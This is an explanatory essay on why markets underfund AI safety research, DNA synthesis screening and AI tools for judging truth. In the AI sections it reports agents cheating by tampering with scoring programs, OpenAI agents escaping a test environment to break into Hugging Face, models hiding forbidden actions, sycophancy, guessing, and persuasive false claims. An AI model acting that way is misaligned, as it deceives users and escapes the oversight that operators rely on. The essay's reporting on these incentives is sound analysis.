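Some biodefence costs very little but puts the companies that provide it at a disadvantage. Laboratories order DNA by sending a supplier a sequence of genetic letters, and the supplier makes the molecule and posts it. Almost all of this trade is harmless, but someone could use it to build a dangerous virus. A careful supplier compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences and, if it finds a match, checks who the buyer is. In 2006 a journalist at *The Guardian* showed why these checks matter by having a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a home address.

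The checks can be cheap. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order to check that a customer is legitimate. But Beal and Alexanian (2025) point out in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* that a careful supplier may also lose customers who want fast delivery and few questions. The supplier bears all of that loss, while the benefit goes to everyone who might have caught the disease.

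Partial screening gives less protection than it seems to. If nine in ten suppliers screen their orders, an attacker only needs to find the tenth. Suppliers that screen can also miss dangerous orders. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology obtained fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 36 of the 38 suppliers they tried.

American rules have relied on the government's power as a customer. A 2024 framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced it with a stricter policy, 15 months after its own deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the changes:

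| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Buyers with federal life-science funding | The same |
| Shortest order to screen | 200 letters, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 letters |
| Evidence that a supplier screens | The supplier's own statement | Tests by a federal standards agency |
| Machines that print DNA in the laboratory | Rules for their sale | The machine must also refuse unapproved jobs |

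Suppliers must also report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA have federal funding, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Many suppliers will therefore have a strong reason to comply, and some may find it simpler to screen every customer. But a supplier that sells only to private customers can still skip screening and undercut its rivals. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole market.

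Large DNA companies support such a law, which is unusual for an industry facing new regulation. They already pay for screening, so the law would mainly raise their competitors' costs. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) warns that the law could entrench big suppliers at the expense of small ones. Publicly available standards and cheap shared screening tools would reduce that risk.

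There is also legitimate disagreement about which sequences to block. Beal and Alexanian report that an industry working group agreed on how to classify 76.4% of the sequences it examined, disagreed about 5.1%, and considered the rest too poorly studied to classify. Suppliers will turn away honest scientists if they block every doubtful sequence, but may face a penalty later if they ship them all. They therefore have reason to resist strict enforcement until the government tells them which orders they may fill.

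American law could influence suppliers abroad, because the United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign companies want access to that market. Britain's screening guidance is voluntary. The European Commission has proposed mandatory screening, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the European Union to adopt the proposal in 2027.

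## Do AI companies spend too little on safety research?

AI companies pay for a good deal of safety research themselves, because a model that disregards instructions or invents refund policies is hard to sell. A drug company, by contrast, can ignore anthrax without losing customers. The concern is that AI companies favour research that improves their products and neglect research that mostly protects other people.

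### Safety work that customers pay for

Early language models often continued a user's text instead of doing what the user asked. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI largely fixed this with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People ranked the model's answers, and the researchers trained it to give answers like those ranked highest. Testers preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, even when the trained model was more than 100 times smaller. Safety researchers had helped develop the method, which soon made ChatGPT useful enough to sell. Companies now have a strong commercial reason to pay for such work.

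The same goes for reliability, because a customer whose AI agent deletes the wrong files will look for another supplier. With misuse, customers value some refusals more than others. A retailer wants its chatbot to turn down obscene requests, but gains little if the chatbot also refuses to help with a biological weapon. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, puts the chance that a single attack of that kind gets past a model's safeguards at 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times against the OpenAI model would have a 77% chance of getting through at least once. Account bans should lower the real figure, and someone who got past the safeguards would still be far from having a weapon. But a failure rate that satisfies a retailer may be much too high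 for the public.

Companies have less reason to study failures that customers would never notice, such as a model that behaves well in every test and turns against its operators years later. They also gain less from developing general safety methods that rivals can copy. The International AI Safety Report 2026 says that competition to release models quickly can lead developers to cut back on testing.

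### Who pays for accidents?

The economic model by Tsoy from October 2026 shows how these incentives work for everyday accidents. One company provides an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency pays through fines or a damaged reputation. The provider pays nothing directly, because it does not fully control how the agencies train and use the model. Events happen in this order:

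1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over its fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The agencies compete for travellers.

An agency's cost for each unit it sells is:

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

The term a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents when nobody has done additional safety training. The amount of the agency's own training data is k, and the amount of the provider's is n. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data is less useful to travel agencies than their own. With ρ at 0.5, 100 of the provider's examples are as useful as 10 of an agency's own. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents fall as training increases.

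The agencies do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from its rivals. The agency gains from this, but those customers aren't new to the industry. With five agencies selling fairly similar trips (a similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β at 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency aims for about 53% more safety training than would maximise their joint profit. However, lower costs also make trips cheaper, and if travellers' savings count too, the agencies fall about 3% short of the best amount.

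The provider is more likely to do too little training. The training helps every agency at once, but the provider must pay for it before bargaining over fees. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and agencies pay by subscription, the provider collects only half of what each agency gains. With ρ at 0.5, it then does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry, assuming the agencies still do some of their own. The agencies would be better off if they all paid the provider to do more, but each negotiates separately and prefers to let the others pay. Drug companies face a similar problem when buyers negotiate prices after the research is finished.

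In this example, the provider's neglect raises the cost of safety but doesn't make the chatbots less safe. The agencies compensate with their own training, so five agencies pay for training that the provider could have done once. The provider's choice determines how safe the chatbots are only if it does so much training that the agencies stop doing their own. It may then do less or more than would maximize the industry's profit, depending on its bargaining power and on how fiercely the agencies compete.

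Tsoy argues that competition from rival providers or free models would lower the provider's fees but not its safety training, as long as agencies find it costly to switch. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider also has little effect on safety training, because the provider charges higher fees to cover it. Additional liability does increase safety training if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the added liability mainly makes AI less profitable for everyone, which leaves less money for safety.

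Tsoy has good reason to leave out catastrophic risk. The formula works only if accidents are common enough for researchers to see them decline as training data grows, and Tsoy assumes that they cost little compared with the industry's profits. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate such a decline, and the losses could exceed everything the companies own. Many of the victims would also be neither buyers nor sellers, and Tsoy's main measure of welfare omits the direct harm that accidents do even to travellers. The model's somewhat reassuring result about bad travel advice therefore doesn't extend to catastrophes.

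### How much would society want to spend?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has studied the extreme risk that Tsoy's model excludes, which is that AI kills everyone. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones shows that the best amount to spend, relative to what people consume, is the product of three numbers:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The 0.01 means that spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The 1% is the chance of extinction over the next two decades. The 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life, in years of consumption. It comes from dividing about $10 million, the value American regulators place on a life when they set safety rules, by about $56,000, the average American's consumption in 2023. The result, 1.8% of consumption, is also nearly 1.8% of GDP here, so it matches the self-interested baseline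 mentioned earlier.

Jones chose 0.01 as a cautious lower limit. His full model instead assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that one year's entire GDP would remove half of that removable part. The danger arrives after ten years. The best spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Almost all of the increase comes from the assumption about how well spending works:

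| | Quick calculation | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the risk from 1% more spending | 0.01% | 0.275% |
| Risk | 1% | 0.67% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | About 102 |
| Best spending relative to consumption | 1.8% | 18.8% |
| Best spending as a share of GDP | 1.8% | 15.8% |

The value of life is lower in the full model because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives, and because heavy safety spending leaves them less to consume, so each remaining dollar matters more to them.

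Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other uncertain inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33.1% of them.

Spending nothing can be right if the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of protection. On Jones's main assumptions, which include a 1% risk, people would give up about 60% of a year's GDP to remove all of the removable risk. By his approximation, the first dollar of spending then buys about $3 of protection. That dollar would buy only 30 cents of protection if the risk were 0.1%, or 60 cents if the risk were still 1% but spending worked only a fifth as well, so in either case people would do better to keep it.

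The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption about how much spending reduces risk. Nobody knows whether spending a year's GDP would remove a tenth of the removable risk, half of it or nearly all of it. Jones tries a wide range of values, but the 8.1% average still depends on the range he chose. He also leaves out future generations. Including just one, the same size as today's population, raises the main estimate from 15.8% to 29.5%.

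Jones compares this spending with the response to Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity to fight a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. Besides research, the spending could include guarding data centres, stockpiling vaccines or delaying a dangerous model. So even if 8% of GDP were the right total, the best amount for safety research could be much smaller.

### Why a company would choose less

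Jones's figures describe what would be best for Americans as a whole. At $10 million a life, a 1% risk of death costs each person $100,000, or about $34 trillion for 340 million people. A company worth $1 trillion that faces a 1% chance of losing everything has an expected loss of $10 billion. Including the lives of 10,000 employees adds $1 billion. The company's total expected loss is therefore about one three-thousandth of the country's.

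A company also controls only part of the risk. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones described the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice for itself leaves everyone worse off. A company that slows down can't stop the others from racing, and if it thinks it is more careful than they are, it has a reason to stay ahead. Jones's paper concludes that without intervention the outcome is almost certainly inefficient, meaning another arrangement could leave everyone better off.

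### What is the world spending now?

Nobody publishes a total for AI safety research, mainly because companies don't report their safety budgets. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power, but a total would need comparable figures from its rivals. For staff, the best count may be an estimate that the researcher Stephen McAleese published in 2025, based on a list of organisations that work on AI safety. The table sets it beside the earlier figures for donations and publications, which measure different things:

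| Measure | Figure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | About $400 million in 2025, and $1 billion expected in 2026 | AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving, the largest donor (rough guesses) | Companies, governments and other donors |
| Staff | About 1,100 in 2025 | Full-time equivalents, of whom about 600 do technical work | People outside the listed organisations, and recent hires |
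| Conference papers | 8.3% in 2026 | Safety papers among those accepted at leading machine-learning conferences | Unpublished work |
| All AI publications | About 2% up to 2023 | Safety articles worldwide | Unpublished work, and everything since |

Company promises are a poor guide to actual spending on safety research. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would give a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that share.

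Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Gilson puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Even with $1 billion from the largest donor, other funders would have to spend about $309 billion a year to reach that, which is more than the US government spends on all its research and development. So actual spending on safety research is surely far below 1% of GDP, and too low in most of Jones's simulations.

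The field might not be able to use $310 billion well, since that would come to about $280 million for each of its 1,100 people. It would first have to train many more researchers, and the best projects would probably get money first, so later spending would achieve less. The comparison is good evidence that more money would be worthwhile if safety research works about as well as Jones assumes, but poor evidence about how much more.

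### The case that companies have reason enough

Companies may do more than this arithmetic suggests, because a reputation for safety can be profitable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, says that when people join because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic also publishes safety methods that its rivals can adopt.

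If that is right, a company can gain from research it gives away, because talented people want to work there. It would then matter less that rivals can copy its methods. But Amodei relies on his own experience rather than data, and he has an interest in believing this. He also accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money" and questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it warned about and preparing to sell shares to the public.

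Customers are a more measurable source of pressure. In December 2026 Gray Swan published results on how often AI agents cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. It ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each one five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The results included:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
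|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The results show that developers can already make agents that rarely cheat, and that some have done so without a law requiring it. They also give buyers a reason to choose one model over another. Most public safety data had come from the developers themselves, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) noted. Buyers can't reward safety they have no way to see, so independent tests may strengthen developers' incentive to make safer models.

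But the worst models were on sale too, and the tracker is too new to show whether customers will abandon them. The results also don't simply rank companies by their concern for safety, since Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%. Tests can also miss some cheating, which is why Britain's AI Security Institute treats the results from the automated cheating monitor in its own evaluations as minimum estimates.

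More importantly, cheating often hurts the customer. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent told to free up space deleted a large file that another team was using. Customers will pay to avoid that, so one would expect low cheating rates from companies that study safety only where it helps sales.

Outsiders can still benefit from that research. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Anthropic reported in August that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Research that makes agents more honest for paying customers may also prevent some larger harms, though nobody can yet say how many.

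Liability also gives companies some reason to spend on safety, but even with compulsory insurance, only up to the amount that a company and its insurer could pay. All of these incentives work best for harms that are frequent, visible and fairly small, so they probably lead to reasonable spending on everyday reliability and too little on preventing rare disasters.

### Two decisions at Anthropic

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic announced new priorities for its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models. The team had long tried to break models into understandable parts and fully explain how they work together. It now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

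A sceptic could argue that AI companies are reluctant to fund long-term safety research, just as drug companies are reluctant to fund long cancer trials. Research on AI models could also take a decade to pay off, and rivals could then use the results.

Lindsey's reasons have more to do with danger than profit. Developers partly monitor models by reading their written reasoning, but newer models can solve more problems without writing the steps down. Lindsey cites this change in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and a similar finding by OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra. AI systems have also attacked real people's computers and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking". A company that sets aside basic research to deal with immediate dangers is not neglecting safety.

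The method had also proved difficult. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) described a similar change at Google DeepMind in December 2025. The two teams may have made the same choice because they learned the same scientific lesson, or because they work under the same commercial pressure. Nothing in the announcements suggests that either team moved into product work, so Lindsey's explanation is more convincing. But if both teams now do less long-term research, universities and public funders will have to do more of it, or it may not happen.

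The other decision was to slow development. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). No law required either step, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted them. A company focused only on this year's revenue would probably not have done this. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its behaviour may be a poor guide to what ordinary companies would do.

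The delay may also have done Anthropic little harm. Smaller-scale research continued, and pausing releases protects the company's reputation if its safeguards against misuse are weak. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

Amodei does not treat voluntary action as enough, and the same essay proposes laws on risk assessment, outside testing and the speed of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had argued in September that companies must invest in preventing harm and also slow down so that this work can keep up. If he is right, more money for safety research would not be enough, because some of the research would come too late. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei offers little argument for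 his claim that AI will turn out well if people do their jobs.

### Can safety research make AI more dangerous?

Some critics think more safety research could do harm, because it can also make AI more capable. Training models on human feedback is the standard example, since it made them better behaved but also helped start the commercial race. Amodei acknowledges a related problem with his own strategy, which is that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices but also speeds the field up.

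Suppose researchers will finish a protection in five years, one year before the danger it guards against arrives. A new project achieves its stated goal by bringing the protection forward a year, but it also brings the danger forward by 18 months. The protection now arrives in four years and the danger in four and a half, so the project has cut the margin from a year to six months.

The overlap also makes progress hard to measure. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues tested dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general ability. A company could therefore report better safety scores just by building a more powerful model. The publication shares in the table above may include some work of this kind, which would make other safety research look less neglected than it is.

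The risk that safety research will also make AI more capable is a better reason to choose projects carefully than to spend less. Companies already want to pay for research that makes AI more capable, so a donor who funds it adds little. Work such as checking for hidden dangerous abilities, or testing whether a model behaves differently when its input suggests that nobody is watching, has less commercial value and is also less likely to speed up the race. Long-term research on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, is harder to judge. Companies may avoid it because its benefits come slowly, but a full account of how models work could also help engineers build stronger ones.

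## Will markets build AI that helps people find out what is true?

Customers want correct answers from AI, but a wrong answer is harder to notice than a deleted file. This matters for "AI for epistemics", tools that help people and institutions judge what is true, forecast, and reason together. Forecasting systems estimate the chance of events such as a war or a rise in interest rates. Fact-checkers compare claims with evidence, and research assistants find and summarise studies. Other tools help groups deliberate. For example, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine reads the opinions of people who disagree about a policy and drafts a statement they might all accept. In tests published in 2024, participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Forethought has proposed speeding up the development of such tools, which would be unnecessary if customers already paid enough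 for them.

### Why buyers may not reward accuracy

People who ask a chatbot a question usually don't know the answer, so they can't easily tell whether the reply is right. Suppose one chatbot is right 95% of the time and a cheaper one 85% of the time, and they sound equally confident. A user who carefully checks ten answers from the cheaper one still has about a 20% chance of finding no mistakes.

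Users may prefer a chatbot that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory, and it could shift belief substantially in both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more afterward than people who heard the case against it. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. So developers know how to reduce the problem, but following user ratings would not have led them to do it.

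Much of the benefit of being well informed also goes to other people. Suppose electing the better of two candidates would be worth $500 to each of 100 million people, or $50 billion in total. If a voter has a one in 10 million chance of deciding the election, choosing correctly produces an expected gain of $5,000 for the country but only 0.005 cents for herself. She may follow politics out of duty or interest, but she has no financial reason to pay $20 a month for a tool that would help her choose.

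### Flattery and advertising

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that praised almost anything users told it, then withdrew it within days. The company explained that it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had little warning from its trials, because the users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

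Other companies' models flatter people too. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

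Companies can reduce flattery in their models. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave flattering replies to under 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%. But so many people complained about losing GPT-4o that the company restored it for paying customers within days. They missed its warmth and style as well as its praise, so the episode is only rough evidence of how much users value flattery.

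Advertising gives companies another reason to care about something besides accuracy. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for Americans on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said that it would label the ads and that they would not influence answers. Anthropic said the same month that Claude would stay ad-free. A company that sells ads can earn more from needlessly long conversations, whereas a subscription company loses money on them because each reply uses computing power. But advertising also pays for access for people who could not afford a subscription.

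Labels help with advertisements that users can see, but a recommendation inside an answer is harder to police. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) reviews research in which conversational AI steered consumers' choices and the consumers did not reliably notice. People rarely spotted manipulative turns in a conversation, though a well-timed warning made them less likely to comply. These experiments show that a company could steer users this way, but they are not evidence that any large assistant does.

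### How often do models guess?

The research firm Artificial Analysis tests whether models admit ignorance. Its benchmark, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, and lets the model decline to answer. The firm calculates what it calls the hallucination rate as:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

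If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines 10, its rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%. It is wrong on only 30% of all the questions, but when it doesn't know, it usually guesses. The firm's results from October 2026, and from November for GPT-6.2 Astra, range widely:

| Model | Developer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
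| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

A model that guesses less may also get fewer answers right. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Carbon scored 54 and Opus 5.5 scored 48. Leaving partial answers aside, these scores and the guessing rates imply that Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, while Opus got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Argon ranked below the top three, the lowest of which scored 46, so it can't have got more than about 48% right. Carbon is safer for someone who can't check the answers, though someone who can might reasonably prefer Opus.

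All four models come from leading companies, so customers evidently don't insist on a low guessing rate. Doing well on one kind of honesty also doesn't guarantee doing well on another, since GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's tests of AI agents. Models may guess partly because of how developers score them. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for admitting ignorance. A model with a 20% chance of being right then gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. If wrong answers were penalized one point, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average.

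Competition has still improved accuracy. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that when Artificial Analysis launched its benchmark in November 2025, only four of 40 models got more answers right than wrong, and the best net score was 13. The lowest guessing rate was 17% in a snapshot that Artificial Analysis published in spring 2026. By October it was 4%, on a harder set of questions. At least one developer has found it worthwhile to train models to decline to answer instead of guessing, and customers can see the difference in a public score.

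### Prediction markets found their customers in sport

Prediction markets are an older tool for forecasting. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents suggests a 40% chance. Anyone can read the price for free, which makes the forecast a public good. The Roosevelt Institute's *Prediction Markets Across Sports, Media, and Finance* describes how these markets, once little known outside policy, academic and intelligence circles, became an established part of American life.

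Sport paid for most of that growth. During the American election in October and November 2024, politics made up 90% of trading on Kalshi, one of the two largest platforms, which did not yet offer sports. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* gives these shares for July 2024 to April 2026:

| Topic | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 80% | 39% |
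| Cryptocurrency | 7% | 20% |
| Politics | 4% | 32% |
| Everything else | 9% | 10% |

The two platforms' combined monthly volume then rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, mostly because of sports (Radde 2026, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*). On 13 September, American professional football alone made up 59% of prediction market volume (ReadWrite 2026, *Prediction Market Volume*). All trading on the 2026 midterm elections came to $2.7 billion (Radde 2026, *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*), about a twentieth of July's total.

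These figures exaggerate the dominance of sport. They count each contract at its possible payout of $1, so someone who spends $5 on contracts priced at 5 cents adds $100 to the volume. This inflates bets on unlikely combinations of results, and combination bets made up 61% of Kalshi's volume on the first full football weekend of the season (Ramsey and Gouker 2026, *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season*). Sports bets also settle quickly, so the same $100 can count dozens of times in a month, while $100 bet on the 2028 election counts once. On Kalshi, politics, elections and economics together had 2.5 times as much money in unsettled contracts as sports, according to a report summarised in DeFi Rate's *New Report*. But sports also lead in money actually paid on Polymarket, with 36.8% against 28.5% for politics, according to calculations in *The Favorite-Longshot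 Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) from trades up to March 2026.

The smaller markets can still produce good forecasts. In one week of January 2026, economics accounted for 0.6% of Kalshi's volume, or $13.6 million, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi, Polymarket Break Records in $5.9B Week for Prediction Markets*. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found Kalshi's economic forecasts valuable to researchers and policymakers. According to Katten's *Federal Reserve researchers find prediction markets deliver forecasting value*, the forecasts had smaller errors on headline inflation than the consensus of professional forecasters, and the interest rate decision they rated most likely on the eve of each Federal Reserve meeting since 2022 had proved correct every time.

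Election markets have a good record too. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that in 2024 the markets forecast the national presidential race better than every poll-based model. They did worse on control of the House of Representatives. A trader who followed FiveThirtyEight's polling model and bet against the prediction market Kalshi would have earned 32 cents per dollar. Markets on individual House districts attracted little money and were less accurate.

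More money in a prediction market doesn't guarantee better forecasts. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 elections. PredictIt, the smallest platform, was the most accurate, and Polymarket, the largest, was the least accurate. It seems that a market needs some informed traders, and that once it has them, extra volume helps less.

Many questions of public importance attract almost no traders on prediction markets. A city might want to know whether a job-training scheme will raise wages in five years. Few people would tie up money that long on a question they don't follow, so the city would have to pay people to forecast it.

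### What persuasion can sell

Campaigns, advertisers and fundraisers will pay for AI that changes people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well it does this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. The debaters had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with people who had a non-political chat, average agreement moved by:

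| Persuader | Points moved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, in the first two experiments | 13.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

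The advantage came mostly from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the AI was limited to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. A customer who buys persuasion therefore has little commercial reason to pay extra for accuracy.

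Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey, and the effect on donations had disappeared.

Persuasion also depends on people agreeing to argue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people one of three experiences:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up
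- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make anyone sit through an argument.

This is a good reason to doubt the most alarming forecasts. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that nobody has shown AI persuasion working outside studies, even though campaigns can easily buy the technology. But a 1-point shift could decide a close election if a popular chatbot argued for one side. Fundraisers' and salespeople's targets sometimes do agree to talk, and even a small improvement would make a tool worth buying for them.

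The same ability can correct mistakes. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points when they were framed as a debate, and by 9 when the AI announced that it would try to persuade. An AI told to persuade without evidence did much worse. But people who believe a conspiracy theory don't think they need correcting, so they are unlikely to pay for it.

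### Buyers who pay to be right

Some customers pay for accuracy because they lose money when they are wrong. Investors pay roughly $30,000 a year for a Bloomberg terminal, largely to get fast and reliable data. Pharmaceutical researchers pay for tools that search and summarise studies, such as Elicit, which began inside a non-profit and is now a public benefit corporation. Lawyers can be fined for errors. In 2023 an American judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

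Even when professionals want accurate tools, the first ones sold may be unreliable. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested legal research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had advertised as avoiding invented cases. The tools gave false or misleading answers to 17% to 33% of questions. But lawyers can look up citations, so sellers have a reason to make the tools more accurate. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, has since worked with Artificial Analysis on a benchmark that gives no credit to work containing a serious fabrication.

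AI forecasting is also improving quickly, and its results are easy to score. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and 0.101 for the best AI model. It projected that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026. Banks and insurers can compare these scores before they buy a forecasting system, but few people can compare the everyday answers of chatbots in this way.

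Social media companies also supply some fact-checking. Community Notes, which X runs, lets volunteers add context to misleading posts. Its algorithm looks for notes that people with different views find helpful. In simplified form, it explains each rating as:

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

If only one political side likes a note, the algorithm attributes the praise to slant and keeps the note's helpfulness score low. X generally shows a note once that score reaches 0.40. More than 90% of proposed notes never appear. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that notes reduced reposts by about 46% after they appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life, because most of the sharing happened before the note arrived.

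Volunteers write the notes for X's Community Notes, so the system costs the company little. It is therefore stronger evidence that a company will host a civic tool than that it will pay for one. In 2025 Meta replaced paid fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system. The volunteers still need reliable sources to link to, and those sources need funding.

### Who would be left out?

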